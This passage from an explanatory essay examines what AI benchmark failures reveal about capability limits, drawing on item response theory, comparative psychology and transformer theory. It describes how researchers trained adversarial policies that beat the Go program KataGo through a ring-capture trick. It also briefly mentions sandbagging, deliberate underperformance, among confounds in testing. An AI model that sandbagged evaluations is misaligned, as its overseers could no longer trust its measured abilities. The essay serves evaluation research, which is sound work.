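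score = *g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + e^(−(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *b*)))

Here *g* is the score from guessing, each *θ* is one ability, and each *a* is that ability's weight in the benchmark. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (mainly visual puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks), and older question-answering tests.

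As of late August 2026, the best models did better than every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, and about as well as skilled generalists in agentic capabilities. In fluid intelligence, they were probably better than the average person but worse than experts. Nobody had run the older question-answering tests on recent models, which is the only reason people still seemed to be ahead on them.

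These positions rest on very little data. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model tend to improve. Even with those assumptions, four of ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently, and in those four the best models were still below average people in fluid intelligence. The index is stronger evidence that one scale isn't enough than it is for the exact positions of people.

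### How far to trust the estimates

Item response theory was designed for exams that thousands of people take. AI benchmarks usually have many more questions and far fewer test-takers. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of estimating question difficulty and model ability. It simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions, using difficulty and ability figures from six benchmarks. The traditional methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable difficulty estimates and model rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

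When only a few models are tested, chance can greatly affect the share that answer a question correctly. If 21 equally able models each have a 50% chance on a question, the standard error of their success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 21), or about 11 percentage points. The observed success rate could easily be a third or two thirds instead of half.

Clustered abilities can also make it hard to rank questions by difficulty. Imagine two questions with difficulties of −1 and 1. A model with an ability of 0 would solve the easier one 73% of the time and the harder one 27% of the time, so relatively few such models would be needed to show which is harder. Models with an ability of 5 would solve both at least 98% of the time, and models with an ability of −5 would almost always fail both. A study with only very strong and very weak models would therefore need a great many of them to tell which question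 was harder.

Errors in the estimates make human and model difficulty look less alike than they are. To allow for this, a tester can split each group at random into two halves and see how well the halves agree. If the true correlation is 0.6, and the rankings have reliabilities of 0.5 for models and 0.8 for people, the observed correlation will be about

0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.38

That is close to what Li and colleagues found for SAT mathematics. The true correlation may therefore be higher than the one they published, but we would need the reliabilities to know by how much.

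### Redrawing the success curve

A total for each band isn't enough to check this premise. The tester needs to know who got each question right, which is one reason why Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want benchmark makers to publish results for individual questions. With those results, the check has four steps:

1. **Rank the questions for people** by the share who solved each one, after removing faulty questions.
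2. **Rank them for models** using other models of roughly similar ability. The tested model's own answers can't be part of this ranking. Otherwise, the questions it missed would count as hard because it missed them, and its score would fall with difficulty automatically. If no other models are available, the tester can run the model many times, rank the questions by half of the runs and score the other half.
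3. **Compare the two rankings**, and compare each with itself by splitting the group in two. A correlation of 0.4 between people and models means something different if two halves of the models agree at 0.9 than if they agree at 0.5.
4. **Redraw the success curve** with the questions in the models' order, and plot people's scores on the same questions beside it.

In the invented test, the tester might start with band five, where the model got 20 of 100 questions right and people averaged 55. Suppose the tester splits the band into the 50 questions that other models solve most often and the 50 they solve least often, and finds that the model solved 19 of the first 50 and 1 of the second.

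If people average 55% on both halves, whatever makes the second half harder for models doesn't make it harder for people. The tester should look for something the questions in that half share, such as diagrams or long lists, then remove it and retest the model. If people average 70% on the first half and 40% on the second, the same questions are hard for both people and models, and the human bands are a reasonable guide to where the model starts to fail.

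## Interpreting failures of an intelligence unlike ours

Leading AI models sometimes miscount the mugs in a picture but can still solve a research problem in physics. We wouldn't trust a person who couldn't count the mugs to solve the physics problem. People and models often find different questions hard, so we can't assume that a model that fails a task people find easy will also fail tasks people find harder.

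### The linear model of intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against what they call the linear model of intelligence, the assumption that we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on a single scale. On this scale, narrow AI, such as a chess program, ranks below people because it can do only a few things, however well. Artificial general intelligence ranks about level with people, and superintelligence surpasses them in practically every domain. Under this model, a mistake that no person would make is strong evidence that a system is below the human level.

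Chilson and Schwitzgebel first object to using "human level" as a point on the scale because people keep moving it. People treated mastery of chess as a high point of human intellect until computers achieved it. The standard also favours what our species happens to be good at. Most people learn a language easily but struggle with abstract logic and can hold very little in working memory. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, but nobody uses them as the standard.

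A system's place on the scale also depends on how much each ability counts. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, discuss a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in which the intelligence of a system *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ *w*_*μ* *V*_*μ*(*π*)

Here *V*_*μ*(*π*) is how well the system does in environment *μ*, *w*_*μ* is the weight of that environment, and the sum covers all environments. If one system does better than another in every environment, it ranks higher whatever the weights. If each does better in some environments, the ranking depends on the weights. In the invented test from the first section, people lead the model by 375 to 356 when all five bands count equally, but the model leads by 642 to 630 when the three easier bands count double. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that any precise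 score for general intelligence has this problem, because someone could always propose equally plausible weights that give a very different score.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's deeper objection is that there may be no single ability to measure. They follow the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several more specific abilities. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear why this should be the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. They instead define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence, and every system is general in some ways and narrow in others.

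### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence *familiar* to the extent that it resembles ours. It can be familiar outwardly, by acting as we do, or inwardly, by using the same mechanisms. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. AI is *strange* because its design, surroundings and goals are so unlike those of any animal. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one domain.

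In a blog post, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023), Schwitzgebel gave the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat a champion at the board game Go by four games to one in 2016. It won partly through moves that experts found bizarre. In the game it lost, it made mistakes that are typical of simple programs and that experts know to avoid.

Critics have cited similar mistakes, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, to argue that image-recognition networks don't understand what they label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that such mistakes reveal blind spots, which people have too. We see two equal lines as unequal in the Müller-Lyer illusion, yet nobody concludes that we lack general intelligence. They also cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that networks fooled by altered pictures were responding consistently to features that people can't see.

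They conclude that an obvious error doesn't by itself rule out general intelligence, even outstanding general intelligence. The same reasoning applies to successes. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't show that they have the other abilities that go with a high score in people. So in the invented test, neither the model's lead on the easier bands nor its deficit on the harder ones is a good basis for a broad claim.

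A single error can still be evidence of weakness. Suppose a capable but strange system gets 1% of easy questions badly wrong and a weak system gets 25% badly wrong. The weak system is then 25 times as likely to fail an easy question picked at random. But people who publish embarrassing errors have often searched for them. Someone who tried 500 easy questions on the capable system would have a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of finding at least one error. A single published error is therefore almost no evidence of weakness unless we know how many questions the person tried.

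### What one failure predicts

Human test scores tend to rise and fall together, which is why a short test can tell us something about a person's other abilities. If two tests have a correlation of *r*, and someone scores *z* standard deviations from the average on one, the best straight-line prediction of their score on the other is

*r* × *z*

standard deviations from the average. With a correlation of 0.6, a person who scores two standard deviations below average on the first test should score about 1.2 below on the second. With a correlation of zero, the first score is no help.

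Psychologists summarise the correlations among human abilities with a general factor called *g*, but they disagree about whether *g* is a real capacity or just a useful statistic, as Oldenburg and colleagues explain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel play down these correlations, but their argument doesn't depend on the correlations being weak. Even if they were very strong, the value of *r* would come from testing people, and we would still have to measure it again for models.

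An AI model can have one ability and lack another, even when the two seem inseparable in people. An online forum post, *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, describes asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401. The same model could write computer code and use dozens of languages. A person who could do all that could surely count to 269. One reader replied that the task is stranger for a model than it looks, because a model produces tokens, not words. The reader compared it to asking a person to talk until they had said 269 words beginning with T.

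Animals also have combinations of abilities that we wouldn't predict from our own. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, summarises a review of 40 years of research. The review argues that psychologists wrongly assume animals' skills cluster as ours do. Its examples are chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows, which are each highly sophisticated in one domain but perform poorly in others that researchers generally believe are linked to it.

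A model's failure on one question may not even predict failure on nearly identical ones. In *Humanity's First Exam*, when a leading model failed, it usually failed only one question in a family of four. We would probably be more concerned if a person consistently miscounted the mugs in one picture.

### Mechanistic chauvinism

Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the tendency to treat any substantial difference between a model's method and people's as evidence that the model's solution isn't general, even when the model does the task as well as people do. For example, they would call a model competent at addition if it had learned a general way to add numbers that differs from the way people do it. A model that only looked up memorised sums would not be competent, because it couldn't handle new ones.

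This bias can affect how someone reads a low score on hard questions. Because the model's errors are so unlike ours, they may decide that its correct answers to easier questions were just tricks. That conclusion needs to be tested separately, with new questions of the same easy kind. If the model was relying on memorised answers, it should fail them. If it passes, its odd errors elsewhere are a poor reason to discount its success.

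Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human cognition is the only proper standard for judging language models, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learn from text that humans wrote. They agree that research has to start by looking for abilities like ours. But they follow the philosopher Ali Boyle in treating human abilities as a template that researchers can revise as they learn more, not as a list of requirements.

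They also warn against building human biology into the definition of an ability. If "reasoning" had to take place in neurons, no computer could reason, whatever the tests showed. They want experiments to be able to answer whether a model can reason, so they would define the ability by the procedure a system follows, regardless of what the system is made of.

Their reply is a good answer to someone who rejects a model's method only because it is unfamiliar, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar methods are as reliable as ours. A method can be general enough to pass every ordinary test and still fail badly in rare cases.

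### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. The program KataGo plays far better than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, so it normally plays better when it searches more.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then captured. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

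| KataGo's search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but extra search clearly didn't solve the problem. Ten million steps would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The attacker plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. No single scale of playing strength can fit all three results. If we apply the previous section's formula for the gap between ability and difficulty to the attacker's 97.3% win rate, the attacker is ln(0.973 / 0.027), or about 3.6 units, above KataGo. On that scale, the attacker should beat amateurs even more reliably than KataGo does.

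One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, and a human professional with that advantage would practically never lose to anyone.

### Three attempted repairs

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a version trained this way, which used only 32 search steps. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games when that version used 4,096 search steps.

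Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on later versions and tried two more. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, because the developer had suggested that convolutional networks might judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large groups. They then trained new attackers against each repaired program:

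| Repair | Games a new attacker won at 65,536 search steps |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The repairs made some attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. However, all three programs in the table still lost to some form of the ring trick. Another attacker found an unrelated trick against a version that had practised on ring positions, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. This attacker won 91% of its games at 512 steps.

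The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program mostly meets opponents that choose moves exactly as it does. They didn't test this directly, and they suggest that more varied opponents or much more training against attacks might still produce a secure program. So the results are good evidence of a lasting weakness in the programs they tested, but not of a limit on every possible Go program.

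### How strong is KataGo?

Despite these losses, KataGo still beats people who play normally. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses in the three years since its release, although many professionals used it. Someone who knew only that it had lost games to a player that amateurs can beat would badly underestimate it.

The losses refute the stronger claim that KataGo plays better than people in every position. According to Tseng and colleagues, even novices can easily learn to handle the ring positions. This is a fair comparison, because people and KataGo face the same stones on the same board. Comparing whole games is less fair. Nobody can make a fixed copy of a human champion and train a program against it for thousands of days of computing time, so we don't know what weaknesses such an attacker would find in people. A champion could also change tactics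 after losing a few games, which the fixed copy of KataGo couldn't do.

KataGo's average result against normal opponents was superhuman, but its worst result against an opponent looking for weaknesses was not, so anyone who calls it superhuman should specify which result they mean.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

Psychologists have argued for over a century about how to tell whether an animal fails a test because it lacks the ability or because the test doesn't suit it. Macphail (1987) took an extreme position in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*. He had reviewed experiments on vertebrates and concluded that none had demonstrated a difference in intellect between any two non-human species. Until one did, he thought scientists should assume there was no difference. He thought humans were more intelligent because we have language.

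Macphail accepted that different species get very different results, but he argued that *contextual variables* could explain the differences. One species may be less hungry, see the signals less well, or have wings when the task requires hands. In his view, only a failure can be evidence that a species lacks an ability, and it is good evidence only after researchers have ruled out such explanations.

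In 1981, Bond and colleagues reported that pigeons did worse than rats in a maze with food at the end of several arms, and attributed this to the pigeons' poorer memory for places. Macphail suspected that the test was at fault. Roberts and Van Veldhuizen later made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the rats in the original study, which supported Macphail's suspicion.

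Macphail's treatment of goldfish was more controversial. When experimenters cut rats' reward from 256 food pellets to 16, the rats slowed to below the speed of rats that had always received 16. Goldfish cut from 40 worms to four didn't slow down. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman had taken this as a sign that rats expect a certain reward and are disappointed, while goldfish form no expectations. Macphail pointed to a later experiment by Bitterman in which goldfish learned to associate a colour with the angle of a line, a kind of learning that was supposed to require expectations. Macphail also noted that even rats don't always show the slowdown. In one kind of runway test, it disappeared when the reward was sugar solution.

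### Varying the conditions

Bitterman agreed that a single failure proves little. In *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (1975), he had pointed out that nobody knows how to make a rat and a fish equally hungry, or how many worms are worth as much to a goldfish as a food pellet is to a rat. He proposed varying the conditions instead of trying to equalise them. If the animals differ whether they are hungry or well fed, hunger probably isn't the explanation.

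One of his examples is how long animals keep trying after food stops coming. Rats persist longer if they used to get food only some of the time than if they got it every time. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, did the opposite at both hunger levels the experimenters tried, so a difference in hunger was unlikely to explain the contrast with rats. The experimenters could vary the type of food, the effort and the signals in the same way.

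Using this method to test every combination of six conditions at three levels each would take 3⁶, or 729, versions of an experiment. Bitterman therefore accepted a sample of these combinations, emphasizing conditions known to matter for the animals that show the effect. He also required that those animals show it under a wide range of conditions. If rats show an effect only occasionally, its absence in a few experiments on fish is weak evidence that fish never show it.

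Both halves of this rule apply to AI models. Suppose a model fails ten versions of a puzzle, with different prompts, formats and time limits. If people solve all ten, this is good evidence that the model differs from people. If people also fail most of them, their success on the rest may depend on an unusually favourable test, and the comparison is much weaker evidence of a difference.

In a commentary printed with Macphail's article, Bitterman wrote that goldfish had failed to slow down with several kinds of food and several measures of their response. Turtles and toads had given similar results. Bitterman accused Macphail of "selective appeal" to context, because Macphail had dismissed this pattern without identifying the condition responsible. Another commentator, Thomas, objected that Macphail's demand for repeated failures was unfair because journals rarely publish negative results.

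The dispute has continued. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from research on birds that species do differ in intelligence. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, accept that no qualitative differences exist but think that species differ in how much researchers have to adjust the context before an animal succeeds. This idea could be useful for models too. If one model needs ten worked examples, a special format and a calculator to solve a problem that another solves from a plain question, the amount of help is worth reporting, even if both succeed.

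### When "different" becomes an excuse

Macphail's critics had a reasonable worry that also applies to strange intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, but a weak system would fail at them too. If a defender of the model can explain every failure by saying the model is merely different, no result could ever show that it lacks an ability.

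Oldenburg and colleagues describe a related problem for *pluralists*, who regard intelligence as many separate abilities that can't be ranked on one scale. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They contrast pluralists with *realists*, who think intelligence is one underlying capacity that systems have to different degrees. Realists tend to see a model's failures as engineering problems that more data or a larger model will fix, while pluralists tend to see them as signs of a fundamental difference. The same failure fits both views, so it can't settle which is right on its own.

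A claim that an AI system differs from us is testable if it implies where the system should fail and where it should succeed. For example, if KataGo has a blind spot for rings of stones, it should have trouble with rings of other sizes and play well elsewhere, and people can check both. Neither prediction follows from the vaguer claim that KataGo thinks differently from us. Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer program also misjudged rings on a smaller 11-by-11 board.

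There is also good reason to keep using human standards, since most people who test a model want it to do human work, such as writing software or reading scans. If a hospital needs a model to read scans and it can't, its intelligence in other respects doesn't help. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument concerns what the failure implies about the model's other abilities, so it doesn't help the hospital decide whether to buy the model.

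Models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which is why Epoch AI can summarise many of them in one index. So a model's failure on one task may predict failures on others, as long as we use correlations measured on models. But these correlations don't put people on the same scale, as researchers found when they tried to add people to Epoch's index.

Some readers of the forum post defended the single scale as a picture of the long-term trend. One expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything within five years. If that happened, the uneven period in between would hardly show on a graph. Another reader tried the 269-word task on OpenAI's o3 and reported that it succeeded, which is a good reason not to treat any one silly mistake as permanent. But someone judging a particular model now can't rely on the long-term trend.

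### Which conclusions survive

However strange a model's way of thinking, its score can still support claims about a specific task. If the questions and conditions are sound, the invented model does solve 20 of the hardest 100 questions, compared with an average of 55 for people. It is also fair to say that the model does worse than those people on questions of that kind, provided the 100 questions are a representative sample.

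Inferring from the 20 that the model would also fail at a neighbouring task, such as planning an experiment, requires evidence that models which fail the first kind of question tend to fail the second. Correlations in human performance can suggest which tasks to try, but they can't replace testing models on those tasks.

Ranking the model below people in general intelligence is mostly unjustified, because the model does better on some questions and worse on others. A ranking is easier to defend when it serves a stated purpose. If a company knows that a job consists of 80% routine questions and 20% hard ones, it can weight the scores accordingly and compare the model with its staff. If the first three bands of the invented test count as routine, the average scores from that test would give the model 83% and people 80% for this job. If the job were 20% routine questions and 80% hard ones, the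 model would score 47% and people 65%.

Even a fair ranking applies only to the model that took the test. In 1950, Alan Turing wrote that when people catch a machine in an error, their superiority holds only over "the one machine over which we have scored our petty triumph".

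## Deciding when a failure does mark a limit

Ruling out faulty questions, unequal conditions, low effort and sandbagging makes it more likely that a model has reached its limit. But testers can't be sure they have thought of every alternative explanation, so they also need evidence in favour of a limit.

### What positive evidence looks like

If a model is at its limit, its score should stay flat as testers give it more reasoning time, more attempts, better tools and further training. Testers need to try all of these, because a score can stop improving with one and still improve with another, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3 once the model could keep its reasoning between moves.

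In the invented five-band test, the model got 20 of the hardest 100 questions right, while people averaged 55. Suppose it scores 22 with ten times as much reasoning, 23 with a calculator and web search as well, and 23 again after training on a thousand worked solutions to other questions. These scores barely differ, but a real gain of 8 or 10 points could go unnoticed, because the difference between two scores near 20 on separate sets of 100 questions has a standard error of about 6 points. With sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to under 2 points.

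The failures should also fall on the same questions from run to run and share a cause, though the cause is harder to establish. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), native speakers of 11 languages and several language models checked the verdicts of the study's main judge, itself a language model. They agreed closely with the judge on whether an answer was right (*κ* of 0.85 to 0.93, where 0 is chance level), but only weakly on what kind of error the model had made (0.05 to 0.35). About half of the failures fitted more than one error category. Two translations had left out an essential condition, so the models solved a different problem and the judge recorded a reasoning failure.

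Varying the suspected cause is safer than inferring it from the wrong answers. If testers think the model can't keep track of more than eight objects, they can write new questions that differ only in having 4, 8, 12 or 16 objects.

The evidence that a failure marks a limit is strongest when a known mechanism predicts where the failures will begin. Suppose a model's design implies that it should start to fail at nine objects, and it does. A faulty answer key or a short time limit would be unlikely to make the failures begin at exactly nine. Researchers can rarely make such a prediction about a language model. The best example concerns models that have to answer immediately.

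### What a transformer can't do in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, using the results of the layer below. This makes transformers fast to train on large amounts of text, but it also means that steps that depend on one another have to fit into the available layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved this formally in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They assumed that for an input of *n* tokens, the network's numbers have roughly log *n* bits of precision, which is more generous than the fixed precision of real models. They showed that a certain kind of logic circuit can do anything such a transformer does in one pass. The circuit's gates compute AND, OR and NOT, or check how many of their inputs are on. The number of gates can grow with the input, but the depth (the longest path from input to output) stays fixed. The class of problems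 that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

Many step-by-step problems appear to lie outside TC⁰, including solving systems of linear equations, finding whether one-way links lead from one point in a network to another, and tracking a machine's state as each input changes it. The proof that a one-pass transformer can't solve them relies on standard but unproved assumptions, for example that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. The proof also applies only to inputs above some length, so a transformer may solve shorter versions easily.

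He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured where the failures begin. Their main problem is equivalent to taking a twelve-sided solid that can sit in 60 positions, reading a list of turns, and naming the final position. A random guess is right 1.7% of the time. They trained small transformers on the problem, showing them the correct position after every turn, and measured how many turns the networks could follow in one pass:

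| Layers | Turns followed |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

A four-layer network could track only about 30 turns, however long the list was. Poor training probably doesn't explain this, because the networks were trained on the correct answer for every step. The network's depth set the limit, as the theory predicts.

A large model may reach this limit only on very long inputs. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate that 32 layers are enough to follow a state-switching machine through 107 tokens and 80 layers are enough for 440,000, so every four extra layers double the length. A model with fewer layers won't necessarily fail at these lengths, since He and colleagues' eight-layer networks managed about 110 steps. The calculations also show only that suitable network settings exist. On an easier problem that a shallow network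 can solve in principle, He and colleagues' networks scored just 25% on lists of 128 steps because training hadn't found the solution.

### How written reasoning lifts the bound

Each token that a model writes and reads back gives it another pass through all its layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much this helps, under slightly idealised assumptions about the network:

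| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | With 1,000 tokens | What the transformer gains |
|---|---|---|
| about log *n* | 10 | very little |
| about *n* | 1,000 | can follow any state-switching machine |
| about *n*² | 1,000,000 | can also find routes through a network of one-way links |
| any fixed power of *n* | | can solve every problem in P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input's length. It covers most of what we call practical computation.

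Experiments by He and colleagues support this. Networks that wrote down the position after every turn were 100% accurate on lists of up to 128 turns. When the researchers replaced the written positions with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Networks that wrote down only some of the positions did no better than chance.

A transformer can't solve some long sequential problems in one pass, but if the same model can solve them by writing out its working, the limit is in the test conditions. Millière and Rathkopf draw the same conclusion about any model that fails with a small reasoning budget. They also describe an experimental model that repeats its internal processing instead of writing more. In one question, someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars has to buy larger jars because something was too big, and the model must say what. The model favoured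 "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

The proofs don't explain every failure. He and colleagues also put the turning problem into words and gave it to Qwen3-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning. It was right 62% of the time with four turns and 29% with eight. On longer lists, no Qwen3 model they tested scored above 7.5%, even when it could finish its reasoning. If errors were independent and equally likely at each turn, 62% on four turns would imply 38% on eight and 24% on twelve, so the model's accuracy per turn must have fallen. The failure may be a limit of these models, but no theorem rules out success here, and a better-trained transformer could still avoid it.

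### What a finite test can certify

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) asked when a limited number of results can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. In their framework, testers can question the model as they like, but they can't retrain it or look inside it.

Random sampling can support a claim about a model's average performance, good or bad, however strange the model is. If a model fails 300 questions drawn at random, testers can be 95% confident that it solves fewer than 1% of questions of that kind, since a model that solved 1% would have only a 5% chance (0.99^300) of failing them all. At the same confidence level, the invented model's score of 20 out of 100 puts its true success rate between about 12% and 28%, well below people's 55%. Both conclusions apply only to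 the conditions of the test.

A capability limit depends on how a model does under the best conditions, which are harder to search for. Wu and colleagues proved that when a model is tested in *m* unrelated environments, the number of answers testers need grows in proportion to *m*, even if they only want to know how badly it does in its worst environment. The same proof applies to its best environment if we swap right and wrong answers. Bitterman's example of six conditions at three levels each gave 729 combinations, so asking 100 questions per combination would take 72,900 answers. Testers need far fewer answers when the environments share many of the same questions, but this wouldn't help much in a search for the best prompt, because two prompts for one question count as different inputs.

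Rule-like claims, such as that a model always adds correctly, are harder still to confirm by testing. There are about 1.1 trillion ways to add two numbers below 2²⁰ (roughly a million). Suppose a model gets all of them right except a block of 275,000 neighbouring sums somewhere in the list. Testers who try a million sums have at most about a 25% chance of hitting the block, so they will probably see a perfect record. Wu and colleagues use this idea to prove that no way of choosing the questions avoids the problem.

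The argument also works in reverse. A model that fails a million sums might still get a hidden block of 275,000 right, so asking questions alone can't establish that a model never succeeds. This hardly matters for addition, because a model that gets 1 sum in 4 million right can't add. It matters more when testers are searching for a prompt that brings out an ability. If one prompt in 4 million would work, testers who tried a thousand would almost certainly miss it, but anyone who knew the prompt could use the ability reliably.

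Testers can get round this if they know enough about how the model works. Wu and colleagues give the example of a program that must report whether a certain set of digits, each 0 or 1, contains an odd number of 1s. If testers know that the program's only possible mistake is to use the wrong set of digits, twenty random inputs would miss that mistake only about once in a million times, because any wrong set gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs. Similarly, a tester who knows how many layers a transformer has can use the proofs about transformers to rule out immediate answers to long enough problems without trying every prompt.

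Wu and colleagues' framework excludes retraining, one of the best ways to look for a hidden ability. If a model's score doesn't improve after training on worked solutions, testers have learned something they couldn't have learned by asking it more questions.

### How much a failure should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a limit after a failure. Let *L* be the claim that the invented model couldn't score 55 on the hardest band under any fair conditions, and *F* the observation that it scored below 55:

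*P*(*L* | *F*) = *P*(*F* | *L*) *P*(*L*) / [*P*(*F* | *L*) *P*(*L*) + *P*(*F* | not *L*) *P*(not *L*)]

The following figures are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a tester starts with even odds that there is a limit. A model at its limit would fail 90% of the time, with the other 10% allowing for luck and memorised answers. A model without the limit would still fail 60% of the time because of faulty questions, low effort and so on. The failure then raises the tester's belief in a limit only from 50% to 60%:

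0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.60

Now suppose the tester corrects the questions, raises the effort, adds tools and trains the model on worked solutions, and the model still fails. If a model without the limit would fail only 15% of the time after all this, belief rises to 86%:

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.86

| Belief before the test | After an unchecked failure | After a checked failure |
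|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 86% |
| 80% | 86% | 96% |

Running the unchecked test ten times can't replace the checks, because the failures may share a cause. If a short time limit caused the first failure, it probably caused the other nine too, and belief should stay close to 60%. If the ten failures were independent, each would multiply the odds by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, and belief would climb from 50% to 98%.

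### One model or the whole method

Even a belief of 86% applies only to the model that took the test, and the software a model runs in can change its score. For the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), researchers gave five models the six problems from the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They ran each model in its developer's own software and in AutoFyn, a system for managing long tasks. Every model that had room to improve scored higher in AutoFyn. GLM 5.2, for example, went from 20.7 to 32.0 points out of 42.

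The models below the frontier failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs across the two set-ups. If their chance of solving it had averaged 15% per run, the chance of 18 failures would have been at most about 5%. This is fairly good evidence of a limit on those models under the conditions tried. But it isn't a limit on language models in general, because Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both set-ups.

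Serious researchers have defended the claim that current models share a limit because of their design. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (February 2026), Song, Han and Goodman surveyed research on how models go wrong and described many of the failures as fundamental, meaning that they usually come from the architecture and appear across many kinds of task.

Researchers' strongest example is the *reversal curse*. A model that has learned "A is B" from its training data often fails to infer "B is A", which people find trivial. The failure is widespread in GPT-style models, which learn to predict each token from those before it, but it doesn't affect BERT, which learns to fill gaps using the text on both sides. This difference in training is therefore a plausible cause. One group argues that larger models won't solve the problem, because most facts appear rarely in text.

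The survey describes several other failures that seem to come from the models' design. Models can answer two questions separately but fail when they have to combine the answers. Even models that reason at length have trouble counting, which researchers attribute partly to how models split text into tokens and represent each token's position. Models trained only on text also make basic mistakes about physical objects, which their makers can't easily fix without giving them some experience of the world. When better prompts or extra training fix a failure in one setting, it often returns in another. If many models keep failing in the same ways, and the proposed causes are features they all share, building a larger model of the same kind may well not help.

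Song told Live Science, in *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, that scale alone was unlikely to fix every reasoning failure, but that language models were clearly part of the route to human-level AI. Federico Nanni, of the Alan Turing Institute, went further in the same article and said that "we've basically found the limits of transformers".

The survey doesn't support Nanni's claim. BERT is a transformer too, so the reversal curse can't be a limit of transformers as such. According to the survey, researchers have also reduced it by adding reversed sentences to the training data, without changing the architecture. Writing out the reasoning helps models combine facts, which fits the idea that part of the trouble is having to answer in one pass. The survey also draws on studies of many models over several years, including the disputed "Illusion of Thinking" experiments, and some of the failures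 it describes had already diminished. For example, GPT-3 largely failed tests of tracking what other people believe, while o1-mini could solve many of the standard ones, though small changes to the wording still caused errors.

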